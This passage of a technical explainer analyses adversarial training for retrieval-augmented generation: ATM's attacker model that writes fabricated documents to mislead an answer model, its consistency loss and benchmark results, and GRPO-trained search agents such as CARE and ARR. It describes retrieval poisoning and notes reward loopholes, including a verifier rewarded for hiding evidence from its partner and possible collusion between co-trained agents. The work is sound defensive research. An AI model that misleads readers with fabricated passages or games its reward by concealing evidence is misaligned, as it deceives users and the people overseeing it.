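$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MITO}} = -\sum_{t}\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t};q,D') + \alpha\sum_{t}\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[P(\cdot\mid a_{<t};q,D)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid a_{<t};q,D')\big]$$

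MITO stands for "multi-agent iterative tuning optimization". The first term is the answer loss on the attacked list. The second, a consistency term, compares the model's next-word probabilities on the two lists at every position in the answer. Zhu and colleagues set its weight $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gave better results on Natural Questions than 0 or 0.5.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For clean-list probabilities $p_i$ and attacked-list probabilities $p'_i$ over the vocabulary, it is

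$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,p'] = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose "Lando" and "Calrissian" are one token each, and the attacked list contains a fabrication about Boba Fett:

| Position | Clean list | Attacked list | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | Lando 0.90, Boba 0.10 | Lando 0.40, Boba 0.60 | 0.551 |
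| Second word, after "Lando" | Calrissian 0.99, other 0.01 | Calrissian 0.98, other 0.02 | 0.003 |

The answer loss is $-\log 0.40-\log 0.98 = 0.94$, and the consistency term adds $0.2\times 0.554 = 0.11$, for a total of 1.05. Nearly all of the total comes from the first word, as with the plain answer loss.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. ATM puts the clean distribution first, so the penalty is largest where the clean list makes a word likely and the attacked list makes it unlikely. The reverse order would put more of the penalty on false names that only the attacked list makes likely. For example, if the clean list gave "Boba" a probability of 0.001 and "Lando" 0.999, with the attacked list's probabilities as before, the divergence at the first word would be 0.91 in ATM's order and 3.5 in the reverse order. In either order, moving probability from "Boba" back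 to "Lando" would reduce the penalty.

### Which way the consistency term pulls

The intended effect is to pull the attacked-list probabilities towards the clean-list ones. If training treats the clean-list probabilities as fixed, the loss at each position simplifies to

$$-\sum_i (y_i+\alpha p_i)\log p'_i + \text{constant}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other word. The minimum is at $p'_i = (y_i+\alpha p_i)/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model therefore trains towards a blend of five sixths reference answer and one sixth clean-list prediction. In the example, the target for "Lando" is 0.983 instead of 1. The term is then a mild form of label softening, and on the way to the target it pushes in the same direction as the answer loss, adding about a sixth to the push on "Lando".

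Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the clean side of the divergence stays fixed. If it doesn't, the model can also lower the divergence by becoming less sure of "Lando" on the clean list, much as a model trained with RAAT's gap penalty can do worse on easy contexts. No term directly opposes this, because the answer loss covers only the attacked list. But the effect is small. In the example, the gradient that lowers the score of "Lando" on the clean list is about 15 times smaller than the one that raises it on the attacked list. The attacked list also contains every document in the clean list, so learning to answer from the attacked list should usually help the model answer from the clean one.

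The loophole is wider in a simplified version of the objective. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) and *Towards AI Search Paradigm* both summarise ATM's goal as maximising

$$G(a\mid q,D')-\text{dist}\big[G(a\mid q,D),\,G(a\mid q,D')\big]$$

where $G$ is the probability of the correct answer. If the distance is the absolute difference, a model with 0.9 on the clean list and 0.4 on the attacked list scores $0.4-0.5=-0.1$. Lowering the clean-list probability to 0.5 raises the score to 0.3, although the model has only become worse. MITO's answer loss is a logarithm with five times the weight of the consistency term, which makes this much less of a concern in the actual training.

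### When the clean-list answer is wrong

Suppose the search returns only passages like the Chewbacca one, which don't name the previous owner, and the model gives "Han" 0.9 and "Lando" 0.1 on the clean list. The consistency term then pulls the model's answer on the attacked list towards the wrong answer, "Han". The blended target becomes 0.85 for "Lando" and 0.15 for "Han".

So a wrong clean-list answer slows learning but can't reverse it. Even if the model gives the correct word no probability on the clean list, the target for that word is at least 83% at $\alpha=0.2$, 67% at $\alpha=0.5$, and 50% at $\alpha=1$. The mistake also needn't last, because the comparison uses the current model and not a frozen copy. If training corrects the answer on the attacked list, the clean-list answer will probably improve too, which would raise the target for the correct word.

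The answer loss is the bigger problem in this case. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* aims for a model that answers accurately as long as enough truthful information is present, but the loss has no such condition. When neither list contains the answer, the model can lower its answer loss only by memorising "Lando Calrissian", which the consistency term slightly discourages. The consistency term also helps a little when the reference answer is wrong. If the dataset listed "Han Solo" as the owner and the model correctly preferred Lando on the clean list, the target would keep about 15% of the probability on "Lando".

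### One round, step by step

A round updates both models once:

1. The attacker writes several fabrications for each question.
2. The answer model scores each fabrication by perplexity.
3. The attacker trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring fabrications for each question.
4. The system adds the fabrications from step 1 to the retrieved documents.
5. The answer model reads the clean and attacked lists and trains on the MITO loss.

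The two lists differ in length, so ATM pads the shorter one at the front to line up the answer tokens before comparing them. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss.

Step 4 adds all the fabrications, including those that lost in step 3. The answer model therefore trains on a sample of the attacker's writing rather than on the worst document the attacker could find. Some of that sample is harmless, such as the first-round fabrication that gave Natalie Portman's correct role in its opening sentence. ATM is only loosely a min-max method, because its inner search for the worst document amounts to one attacker update per round.

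The fabrications also become outdated within a round, because the attacker wrote all of them before the answer model began to change. In Ivgi and Berant's terms, this procedure falls between offline augmentation, which attacks a model once, and online augmentation, which attacks it at every step. Zhu and colleagues list a more efficient online version as future work.

In this printed order, the answer model first trains against a trained attacker in round 2, so the attacker's training can help only from then on. The answer model never trains against the attacker produced in round 3. The timing is somewhat uncertain because the listing's subscripts assign round 1's documents to attacker 1, which doesn't exist until the update several lines later. If the released program rewrites the documents after each update, the attacker used in every round has had one more update than in the printed order.

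### The test

Each test question comes with ten documents. Five are search results from 21 million Wikipedia passages, and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger relative of the attacker's Mistral model, fabricated the other five. The table gives exact match before the slash and, after it, a looser score that counts any response containing a reference answer as correct.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
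|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, untuned | 23.55 / 33.21 | 29.62 / 56.52 | 8.46 / 38.29 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 31.80 / 35.57 | 55.30 / 66.86 | 40.10 / 42.42 |
| RetRobust 13B | 47.26 / 50.46 | 58.39 / 66.72 | 38.05 / 49.47 |
| ATM 7B, initial tuning only | 46.26 / 49.73 | 57.81 / 66.63 | 44.93 / 46.75 |
| ATM 7B, round 1 | 49.53 / 53.05 | 57.83 / 66.74 | 46.51 / 47.59 |
| ATM 7B, round 2 | 54.21 / 57.73 | 59.77 / 69.33 | 47.28 / 48.91 |
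| ATM 7B, round 3 | 53.74 / 56.06 | 58.15 / 67.93 | 47.35 / 48.53 |

Initial tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the untuned model. On Natural Questions, it raises exact match by 22.7 points, and the first two adversarial rounds add another 8.0. Part of the gain from initial tuning comes from shorter answers. On WebQuestions, the untuned model scores 8.46 by exact match and 38.29 by the looser rule, so it often gave the right answer in too many words, even though the prompt asks for a very short phrase. By the looser rule, initial tuning gains 16.5 points on Natural Questions and only 8.5 on WebQuestions.

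The 8-point gain from the two adversarial rounds on Natural Questions is harder to attribute to answer style, because the looser score rises by the same amount. On the standard test set of 3,610 questions, the gain is about 287 more correct answers, well beyond what the choice of test questions could produce by chance. The two rounds add only 2.0 and 2.4 points of exact match on the other two datasets.

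The gains come in different rounds on different datasets. Round 1, which uses the untrained attacker according to the printed algorithm, adds 3.3 points of exact match on Natural Questions, almost nothing on TriviaQA and 1.6 points on WebQuestions. Round 2 adds 4.7, 1.9 and 0.8 points, respectively. Training the attacker may have contributed to the round 2 gains, but that round also gives the answer model another pass over the questions with new documents. Round 3 brings almost no gain on any dataset and lowers exact match on TriviaQA by 1.6 points.

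### ATM against the other methods

On Natural Questions, ATM after two rounds leads RetRobust by 7 points, although RetRobust has nearly twice as many parameters. RAAT scores 48.06, 6 points behind ATM. On TriviaQA, RAAT has the higher exact match, 60.64 against 59.77, but ATM has the higher F1, so neither is clearly better. After a third round, ATM would trail RAAT by 2.5 points of exact match.

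Which model does better on WebQuestions depends on the scoring rule. ATM leads RetRobust by 9 points on exact match, but RetRobust is slightly ahead under the looser rule, 49.47 to 48.91. ATM's exact-match lead seems to come from matching the dataset's phrasing of answers.

The test also suits ATM better than the competing methods. ATM's answer model was trained on long lists that included documents made up by a language model. RetRobust was trained with one passage at a time and no deliberately false ones. RAAT's contexts held at most two passages, and its false passages were edited copies of true ones. RAAT still comes out ahead on one measure, which is a good result for a much simpler method. The amount of training data also differs. RAAT used 4,500 questions and RetRobust about a thousand for Natural Questions, while ATM drew on the training splits of three datasets. At one point Zhu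 and colleagues attribute their lead over RetRobust and Self-RAG mainly to the larger amount of data used in adversarial tuning.

They also varied the number of fabrications from 0 to 9 while keeping the list at ten documents. ATM's scores declined more smoothly than those of the other models, and with few fabrications it scored about as well as the best of them. But each added fabrication replaces a search result, so the golden passage is also missing more often. The curves therefore reflect both resistance to fabrications and the ability to answer when the evidence is missing.

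### Better answers without any documents

ATM's answer model also improved when it had no documents to read. Closed-book exact match on Natural Questions rose from 24.21 after initial tuning to 25.62, 27.40 and 28.80 after the three rounds, and on TriviaQA it rose from 35.79 to 38.95. The adversarial loss contains no closed-book task, so this improvement is a side effect of training on attacked document lists.

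The likely cause is that some attacked lists contain no golden passage, or so many fabrications that recalling the answer is easier than finding it. The model then learns facts from the training questions, or learns to rely more on its memory. Either would raise its score on this test without improving its reading. Memory probably explains only part of the gain, because over the first two rounds the score with documents on Natural Questions rises by 8.0 points and the closed-book score by 3.2. In round 3, however, the closed-book score keeps rising on all three datasets while the score with documents falls on two of them, which fits a shift from using documents towards using memory. Such a shift would harm a system meant to supply facts that the model never learned. Testing the answer model on events after its training data ends would show whether the shift has happened.

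### What the training costs

Zhu and colleagues updated every parameter of both models, using 16 A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Full training in mixed precision with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, not counting the memory for the documents. One processor can't hold that, so ATM splits the optimiser's data across several.

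The consistency term adds a second forward pass, over the clean list, for every training example. If the clean list is half as long as the attacked one, this adds about 17% more computation if the clean side is held fixed and 50% if it isn't. The attacker adds further computation because it must write whole documents for every question in every round, and the answer model must score each one. Zhu and colleagues list the relatively long training time as a limitation.

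### Use at Baidu

*Towards AI Search Paradigm*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, describes ATM as part of the design of an AI search system. The system has four language-model agents: a Master judges how hard a query is, a Planner breaks hard queries into steps, an Executor runs searches and other tools, and a Writer composes the answer. ATM trains the Writer to be robust to noisy search results, using the same four initial tasks and the same loss. ATM came from Beihang University and Baidu, and two of its developers, Lingyong Yan and Dawei Yin, also worked on the search paper, so this is not independent adoption.

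Baidu's design adds a second method, PA-RAG, which trains the Writer on pairs of better and worse responses. The training targets completeness first, then robustness, then citations, and the paper reports that changing this order can lower performance. In the robustness stage, the input combines up to five golden documents with four noisy ones. Two of the noisy documents are on topic but lack the answer, and the other two come from the search results of other questions. The preferred response is one that GPT-4o wrote from the golden documents alone.

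PA-RAG's method is close to ATM's consistency term, since both use an answer from a cleaner context as the target for a noisier one. PA-RAG compares whole responses, whereas ATM compares probabilities word by word. PA-RAG's target should also be wrong less often, because its clean context contains only documents with the answer in them, while ATM's contains whatever the search returned. PA-RAG uses fixed noise and has no attacker.

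The paper compares the complete AI search system with Baidu's previous web search. Professional annotators saw pairs of results without knowing which system produced them. The two systems tied on simple queries. The new system's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 5 percentage points on moderately complex queries and by 13 on complex ones. In a live test on 1% of traffic, users reworded their queries 1.45% less often and spent 0.52% more time on the results.

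None of these figures isolates the effect of ATM, because the new system differs from the old one in its planning, tools, ranking and answer writing. The largest gain came on complex queries, where planning should matter most. Better evidence would be a live comparison of two Writers, one with adversarial training and one without, on queries whose search results contain false pages.

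## Adversarial reinforcement learning for multi-step search

ATM's answer model reads one list of documents and then answers. Many newer systems use a *search agent*, an answer model that also writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again if needed. A misleading passage can do more damage in a search agent because it changes what the agent looks for next.

Suppose the question is which actor in *The Empire Strikes Back* played the previous owner of Han Solo's ship. The answer is Billy Dee Williams, who played Lando Calrissian. If the first search returns a fabricated passage saying that Boba Fett owned the ship and the agent accepts it, the agent will next search for who played Boba Fett. The results will accurately name Jeremy Bulloch and contain no hint of the mistake. The agent may never retrieve the passage about Williams. An agent that resists misleading passages 90% of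 the time resists three in a row only 73% of the time, unless it goes back and checks.

Training data is also harder to prepare for a search agent. RAAT can compare four ready-made contexts, but a search agent's second set of results depends on its first query. Datasets usually supply the final answer without the queries that lead to it, so the ordinary next-token loss has no target for most of what the agent writes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the final answer.

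### Group relative policy optimisation

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent makes $G$ attempts at the same question, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its *advantage* measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Four attempts at the *Star Wars* question might go like this, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

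| What the agent did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found Lando, then looked up his actor | Billy Dee Williams | 1 | +1 |
| Accepted the fabrication, then looked up Boba Fett's actor | Jeremy Bulloch | 0 | −1 |
| Found Lando, then misread the cast list | Harrison Ford | 0 | −1 |
| Accepted the fabrication, then guessed from the cast list | Billy Dee Williams | 1 | +1 |

Training makes the words of the first and last attempts more probable and those of the other two less probable. It skips the retrieved text, which the agent didn't write. For each word, the objective is

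$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a word from a successful attempt gets no further push once it has become 20% more probable, which keeps any one batch from changing the agent too much. Most versions also penalise drift from a reference model, as DPO does.

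Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training discourages the third attempt's correct first step and reinforces the fourth attempt's acceptance of the fabrication. Xu, Yan and colleagues object to rewarding only the final answer for this reason in *Adversarial Yet Cooperative* (2026), since a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. The errors should partly average out over many attempts, because accepting a fabrication usually leads to a wrong answer, but learning is slow.

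If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The chance that four attempts include both a success and a failure is 88% when the agent succeeds half the time and 19% when it succeeds 5% of the time. The agent therefore learns nothing from an adversary that always wins, and the most useful adversary wins about half the time. This conflicts with min-max training, in which the adversary is trained to win as often as it can.

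The same property gives some protection against contexts that contain no answer. In worst-case selection, such a context dominates training because it has the highest loss, whereas in GRPO it has no effect as long as every attempt fails. But if one of $G$ attempts succeeds by a lucky guess, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 7.9 when $G=64$, so training strongly reinforces the guess.

### CARE: rewriting the noise to lower the reward

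The method closest to ATM for this setting is CARE, from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It is meant to protect multi-step systems against both ordinary retrieval noise and fabricated documents. A reward model scores the accuracy of the agent's response. The adversary rewrites noisy samples to lower that score, and the agent then trains on them by reinforcement learning to raise it. If $c$ is the noisy context for question $q$, $a_\theta(q,c)$ the agent's response and $R$ the reward model's score, the idea is

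$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\min_c\; R\big(q,\,a_\theta(q,c)\big)\Big]$$

The maximum and minimum have changed places because the agent now raises a reward where earlier methods lowered a loss.

The adversary uses *text gradients*, which are a language model's written advice on how to change a text to move its score, much like the criticism in RADAR. Such an adversary is prompted and need not change any parameters, unlike the attacker that Zhu and colleagues trained for ATM. It can adapt a document to one question, but it has to start again on the next. It is also likely to take a lot of compute, since measuring each revision's effect on the current agent requires rerunning the whole search.

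The adversary and the agent both depend on the same reward model, so its mistakes affect the training of both. If it wrongly marks "Williams" as incorrect because the reference says "Billy Dee Williams", the adversary could lower the score with a document that leads the agent to use only the surname. The agent would then learn to write full names instead of resisting false documents. Exact match has the same weakness, but a learned scorer may have more errors to exploit, and they are harder to list.

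The agent and the adversary train alternately, moving from easy samples to hard ones. Ren and colleagues use this order to make optimisation smoother. It could help because, under GRPO, a hard sample is useful only once the agent sometimes succeeds on it. The order also limits the adversary, since its strongest documents enter training only when the agent has a chance of succeeding against them.

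Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperforms other methods on datasets of multi-step questions under several kinds of noise. They contrast it with supervised fine-tuning on noise chosen in advance. CARE differs from that approach in both its training algorithm and its adaptive noise, so a better overall score can't be credited to the adversary alone. A fair control would use the same reinforcement learning, also progressing from easy to hard, on noisy samples fixed before training.

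### A verifier that competes with the reasoner

In Xu and colleagues' system, called ARR (Adversarial Reasoning RAG), the opposition comes from criticism and the documents are ordinary search results. The team includes two of ATM's developers. Two language models share the work:

1. The *reasoner* thinks about the question and writes a search query.
2. The *verifier* reads the query and the top three Wikipedia passages, picks out the relevant ones and sends them back with a supporting or critical comment.
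3. The reasoner assesses this feedback and either searches again or proposes an answer.
4. The verifier checks the proposal and gives its own final answer.

The reasoner's model then reads the whole exchange and writes the answer that counts. GRPO trains both models, using five attempts per question with up to five turns each. The verifier is therefore a trained opponent, though it is an opponent only in part. Each model $\alpha$ gets the reward

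$$r^{\alpha} = \mathrm{F1}^{\alpha} + \lambda\,\max\big[\text{bin}(\mathrm{F1}^{\alpha}-\mathrm{F1}^{\bar\alpha}),\,0\big]$$

The first term of an agent's reward is the F1 score of its own answer. The second is a bonus for beating its partner $\bar\alpha$, rounded to coarse steps so that small differences in wording earn nothing. Xu and colleagues want the two agents to agree based on the evidence rather than out of habit. Habitual agreement would be a mild form of the collusion that can arise between co-trained agents.

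In GRPO, the bonus can discourage correct answers because the verifier was also correct. Suppose the reasoner answers correctly in four attempts and the verifier fails in one of them. Without the bonus, the rewards are equal and there is no update. With it, the reasoner's advantages are +1.73 for the attempt in which the verifier failed and −0.58 for each of the other three, however small $\lambda$ is, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The bonus creates a signal where there was none, as Xu and colleagues intend, but that signal may not be useful.

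It also rewards the verifier for misleading the reasoner. The verifier decides which passages the reasoner sees. If it shows the reasoner the passage about Lando and both models answer correctly, the verifier earns 1. If it hides that passage and only the verifier answers correctly, it earns more than 1.

A second reward works against this. It applies only to the verifier, and only to the words of its comments:

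$$A_{\text{proc}} = \mathrm{F1}^{\text{reasoner}}\cdot e^{-H}\cdot s\cdot A_{\text{impact}}$$

- $H$ is the verifier's average uncertainty about its next word, so confident comments count for more.
- $s$ is +1 if the retrieved passages contain the correct answer and the comment includes it, −1 if the comment leaves it out, and 0 if the passages never contained it.
- $A_{\text{impact}}$ runs from 0.2 to 1 and is highest when the reasoner's uncertainty falls steadily over its last three steps.

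The first factor gives the verifier no credit for comments that lead to a wrong answer. But it also cancels the penalty for hiding the answer whenever hiding it works, because the reasoner's F1 is then zero. Applying the factor only when $s$ is positive would preserve the penalty.

The formula also doesn't directly reward the verifier at the step where a multi-step search is most likely to go wrong. In the *Star Wars* example, the first search returns passages about who owned the ship, which name Lando but not Billy Dee Williams. So $s$ is 0, and the verifier gets no direct credit for rejecting the Boba Fett fabrication. The argument behind $A_{\text{impact}}$ has a similar limit. Xu and colleagues show that an ideal agent's uncertainty falls with each search if every retrieved document provides information about the correct answer. But a convincing fabrication also lowers uncertainty while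 moving the agent away from that answer.

ARR nevertheless did better than the other search agents in the comparison. The table gives the F1 score averaged over seven question collections.

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other method | 43.7 | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| Full ARR | 47.2 | 53.1 | 57.5 |
| Without the bonus for beating the partner | 45.1 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
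| Without the verifier's second reward | 44.4 | 48.0 | 54.6 |

In the ablation, the competitive bonus adds about 2 points on the older models and 0.9 on Qwen3. The 0.9-point gain could easily be chance, since six of the seven test sets were samples of 512 questions and the other had 125. Without the bonus, ARR still leads the best other method on Qwen3 by 4.5 points, so most of its advantage there comes from having a second model, the way that model is rewarded, or the extra computation.

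Xu and colleagues tested whether ARR benefits merely from a second try. They gave Search-R1, a search agent, two attempts at each question and counted it as correct if either was right. This scoring favors Search-R1, since a real system wouldn't know which attempt to choose. On Qwen3, ARR still had the higher exact match, 49.8 against 46.3. Both ablated versions keep a trained verifier, so they don't test whether a prompted one would do as well. The tests also use ordinary search results, and a verifier that is good at finding relevant passages may still accept relevant passages that are false.

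### Noise that rises with the agent's success

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the control that CARE needs. Its agents handle customer service, food delivery and travel bookings and have no search corpus, but their errors also carry over from one step to the next. Qwen2.5 72B, a language model that is not trained to defeat the agent, simulates the noisy environment. It makes users vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and makes tools fail or return truncated, misleading or padded results.

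The amount of noise adapts to the agent's performance. The agent makes 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them noisy. The system compares the success rates on clean and noisy attempts, and when the gap for one type of noise falls below 5 percentage points, it makes that noise harder and more frequent. Noise therefore increases only after the agent has learned to handle it, whereas a min-max adversary would focus on the noise the agent handles worst.

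A small gap can also mean that the agent usually fails with or without noise. On the travel tasks, the untrained 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded 1.75% of the time without noise and 0.75% with it. The gap is 1 percentage point, so the rule would classify this agent as robust and add noise. Dividing the noisy success rate by the clean one would avoid this mistake.

Mixing clean and noisy attempts creates another problem for GRPO. Suppose two clean attempts succeed and two noisy ones fail. If all four are pooled, they get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training discourages whatever the agent did under noise, even if nothing could have worked. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the mean and standard deviation separately for clean and noisy attempts. An attempt then counts as good only if it beats others made under similar conditions, so in this example all the advantages become zero.

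They retrained the agent without each part of the method and tested it on food delivery. The scores are the percentage of successful attempts.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

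Fixed noise in some of the attempts accounts for 4 of the 5.5 points gained over training without noise, and adaptively raising the difficulty adds the other 1.5. The scores are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 attempts per test. If so, those 1.5 points are 6 more successes, too few to rule out chance. Mixing noisy and clean attempts has a much larger effect, since an agent trained with noise in every attempt ended up barely better than an untrained one, even on the clean test.

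Averaged across all six kinds of task, the full method beat the same algorithm trained without noise by 3.8 points on noisy tests for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. On noise-free tests, the gains were 1.3 and 1.8 points. The trained agent also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks, 11.4 per task against 13.7, so it wasn't succeeding simply by trying more often. Several of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark, which divides noise into user and tool noise as the training does, so the larger gains under noise may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

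Misleading results are only one of the seven kinds of noise, and the ablations vary all seven together. An agent could get most of these gains by learning to retry failed tools and ask vague users for details, and still be misled by a false document.

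## Why adversarial co-training becomes unstable and how it is steadied

When an attacker and an answer model train against each other, every update to one changes the problem the other is solving. Ordinary training lowers a single loss, and small enough steps normally make progress. With two opponents, each can take a step that would lower its own loss if the other stayed fixed, yet together they can move away from the solution, even in a game with only two parameters and no randomness.

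### The smallest unstable game

One player chooses $x$ to minimise the product $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. In RAG, $x$ could be how much more the answer model trusts encyclopaedia-style documents than news-style ones, and $y$ how much more often the attacker writes its lies in the encyclopaedia style. The product is high when the attacker favours the style the model trusts more. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither has a preference for the other to exploit.

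If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t,\qquad x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. The players also circle the solution about once every 63 steps. In each cycle, the attacker adopts the style the model trusts, the model learns to distrust it, the attacker switches styles, and the model's trust swings back. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that simultaneous updates diverge in such games at any step size, so a smaller step only slows the divergence.

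*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses two other update rules for this game. With alternating updates, the second player responds to the first player's new position. With extrapolation, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and apply them from their positions before the trial step. Every run in the table starts from $x=1$, $y=0$ with a step size of 0.1, and the last row adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}cy^2$ on the attacker, with $c=0.5$.

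| Update rule | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | Stays between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty on the attacker | 0.14 |

Co-training language models can be unstable for the same reason, since each player computes its update against an opponent that is about to change. But in the game with $x$, no value of $x$ is good in itself, whereas much of what an answer model learns, such as reading names carefully, helps against every attacker. This should steady training much as the penalty does. ATM's two objectives are also not exact opposites, because its attacker raises the perplexity caused by one fabrication alone, while its answer model trains on the whole list.

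ATM also ran for only three rounds, too few for a slow outward spiral to develop. But each round contains many gradient steps, so one model could over-adjust to the other's last update. RAAT avoids this kind of instability because its adversary is a selection rule with no parameters to train.

### ATM's scores from round to round

Zhu and colleagues trained ATM with four different weights on its consistency term, which pulls the answer model's predictions on the attacked list towards those on the clean list. The table gives exact-match scores after each adversarial round. Before the first round, the model scored 46.26 on Natural Questions and 57.81 on TriviaQA.

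| Weight $\alpha$ | Natural Questions, rounds 1, 2, 3 | TriviaQA, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.21, 46.88, 48.06 | 58.04, 58.79, 55.30 |
| 0.1 | 50.98, 53.39, 52.97 | 57.07, 59.56, 59.62 |
| 0.2 | 49.53, 54.21, 53.74 | 57.83, 59.77, 58.15 |
| 0.5 | 45.52, 44.36, 41.70 | 56.12, 57.31, 57.07 |

On Natural Questions, the score rises by less than 2 points over three rounds without the term, but by 8 points by the second round with a weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, the score falls every round and ends 4.6 points below where it started. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the term makes training steadier at a low weight but unstable at a high one.

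A strong consistency term can suppress learning because more of the training target then comes from the model's own guess on the clean list, which may be wrong. That guess makes up a third of the target at a weight of 0.5 and a sixth at 0.2. The correct answer still makes up the larger share, so this would slow learning but shouldn't push the model below its starting score.

Alternatively, the model may learn to rely less on its documents. The consistency term is zero whenever the model gives the same answer to both lists, right or wrong, so the model can satisfy it by ignoring the documents. This does little harm to accuracy on training questions once the model has memorised the answers. It would do a lot of harm on new questions, since even the default model answered only 28.8% of Natural Questions correctly without documents. The same score for the model trained at 0.5 would test this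 explanation, but Zhu and colleagues don't report it.

TriviaQA doesn't show the same pattern. With the consistency term at 0.5, the score ends about a point higher than it was after round 1. The largest drop in round 3 is 3.5 points, and it occurs without the consistency term.

All these figures come from single runs without error bars. The drop from 54.21 to 53.74 amounts to 17 of the 3,610 questions. If the two models differ on a tenth of the questions, the choice of test questions alone would often produce a gap that large. At a weight of 0.1, exact match also drops in round 3, but the looser score, which accepts any response containing the answer, rises by half a point. The decline at a weight of 0.5 is about 138 questions, too many for the choice of questions to explain, though one bad training run still could. Repeating each setting with a few random seeds would show whether each decline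 is consistent or came from one bad run.

### Mismatched opponents, cycling and forgetting

An answer model trained with GRPO learns nothing from an attacker that always wins or one that never wins. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems outside RAG in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning, trains one language model to write and a second, the judge, to tell its texts from real ones. The writer's reward is the judge's estimate of how likely its text is to be real. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead, they skip its updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%, and force an update after at most 50 skips. They don't report a run without this rule.

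A judge that is too weak limits the writer. On arithmetic puzzles written as code, the writer scored 0.72 out of 1 when trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 0.88 with a 32-billion-parameter one. A frozen judge can also let the writer become repetitive. Bou and colleagues told a fixed commercial model that the real research abstracts were biomedical, then rewarded a writer for fooling it with generated ones. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, the abstracts became biomedical and stayed varied. The two judges were different models and scored texts differently, so freezing may not explain the whole contrast. Still, an attacker trained too long against one fixed answer model could plausibly settle on a single trick in the same way.

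In Bou and colleagues' largest experiment, on grant proposals, the judge's accuracy on current texts repeatedly fell and recovered, resembling the circling in the $xy$ game, but its accuracy on old texts stayed high. The judge had kept what it learned, so the writer couldn't regain its advantage by returning to an old tactic. Bou and colleagues interpret the pattern as a moving curriculum, and the writer got better at fooling outside judges, though unevenly. A fluctuating score is therefore weak evidence of harmful cycling without a test on earlier attacks.

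Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, propose a measure of forgetting for chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They take the attacks that succeeded at time $t_0$, replay them against the model at a later time $t$, and average the change in success rate:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

A positive value counts as forgetting, but this measure misses the most typical case. Suppose a type of fabrication fools an answer model 90% of the time in round 1, 10% in round 2 and 80% in round 3. The model has forgotten a defence, but comparing round 3 with round 1 gives −10 points, an apparent improvement. Comparing each round with the lowest success rate so far would give +70 points. Saving every round's fabrications would make this test possible for ATM, but the paper reports no such result.

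Forgetting is more likely if the attacker narrows to a few tactics. Yu and colleagues measure this narrowing by dividing the entropy of the attacker's tactics by the maximum possible entropy. An attacker that uses all ten available kinds of lie equally often scores 1, while one that uses only two of them equally often scores 0.30. They argue that a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender, which gives the attacker no incentive to explore.

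### When the opponents agree on a mistake

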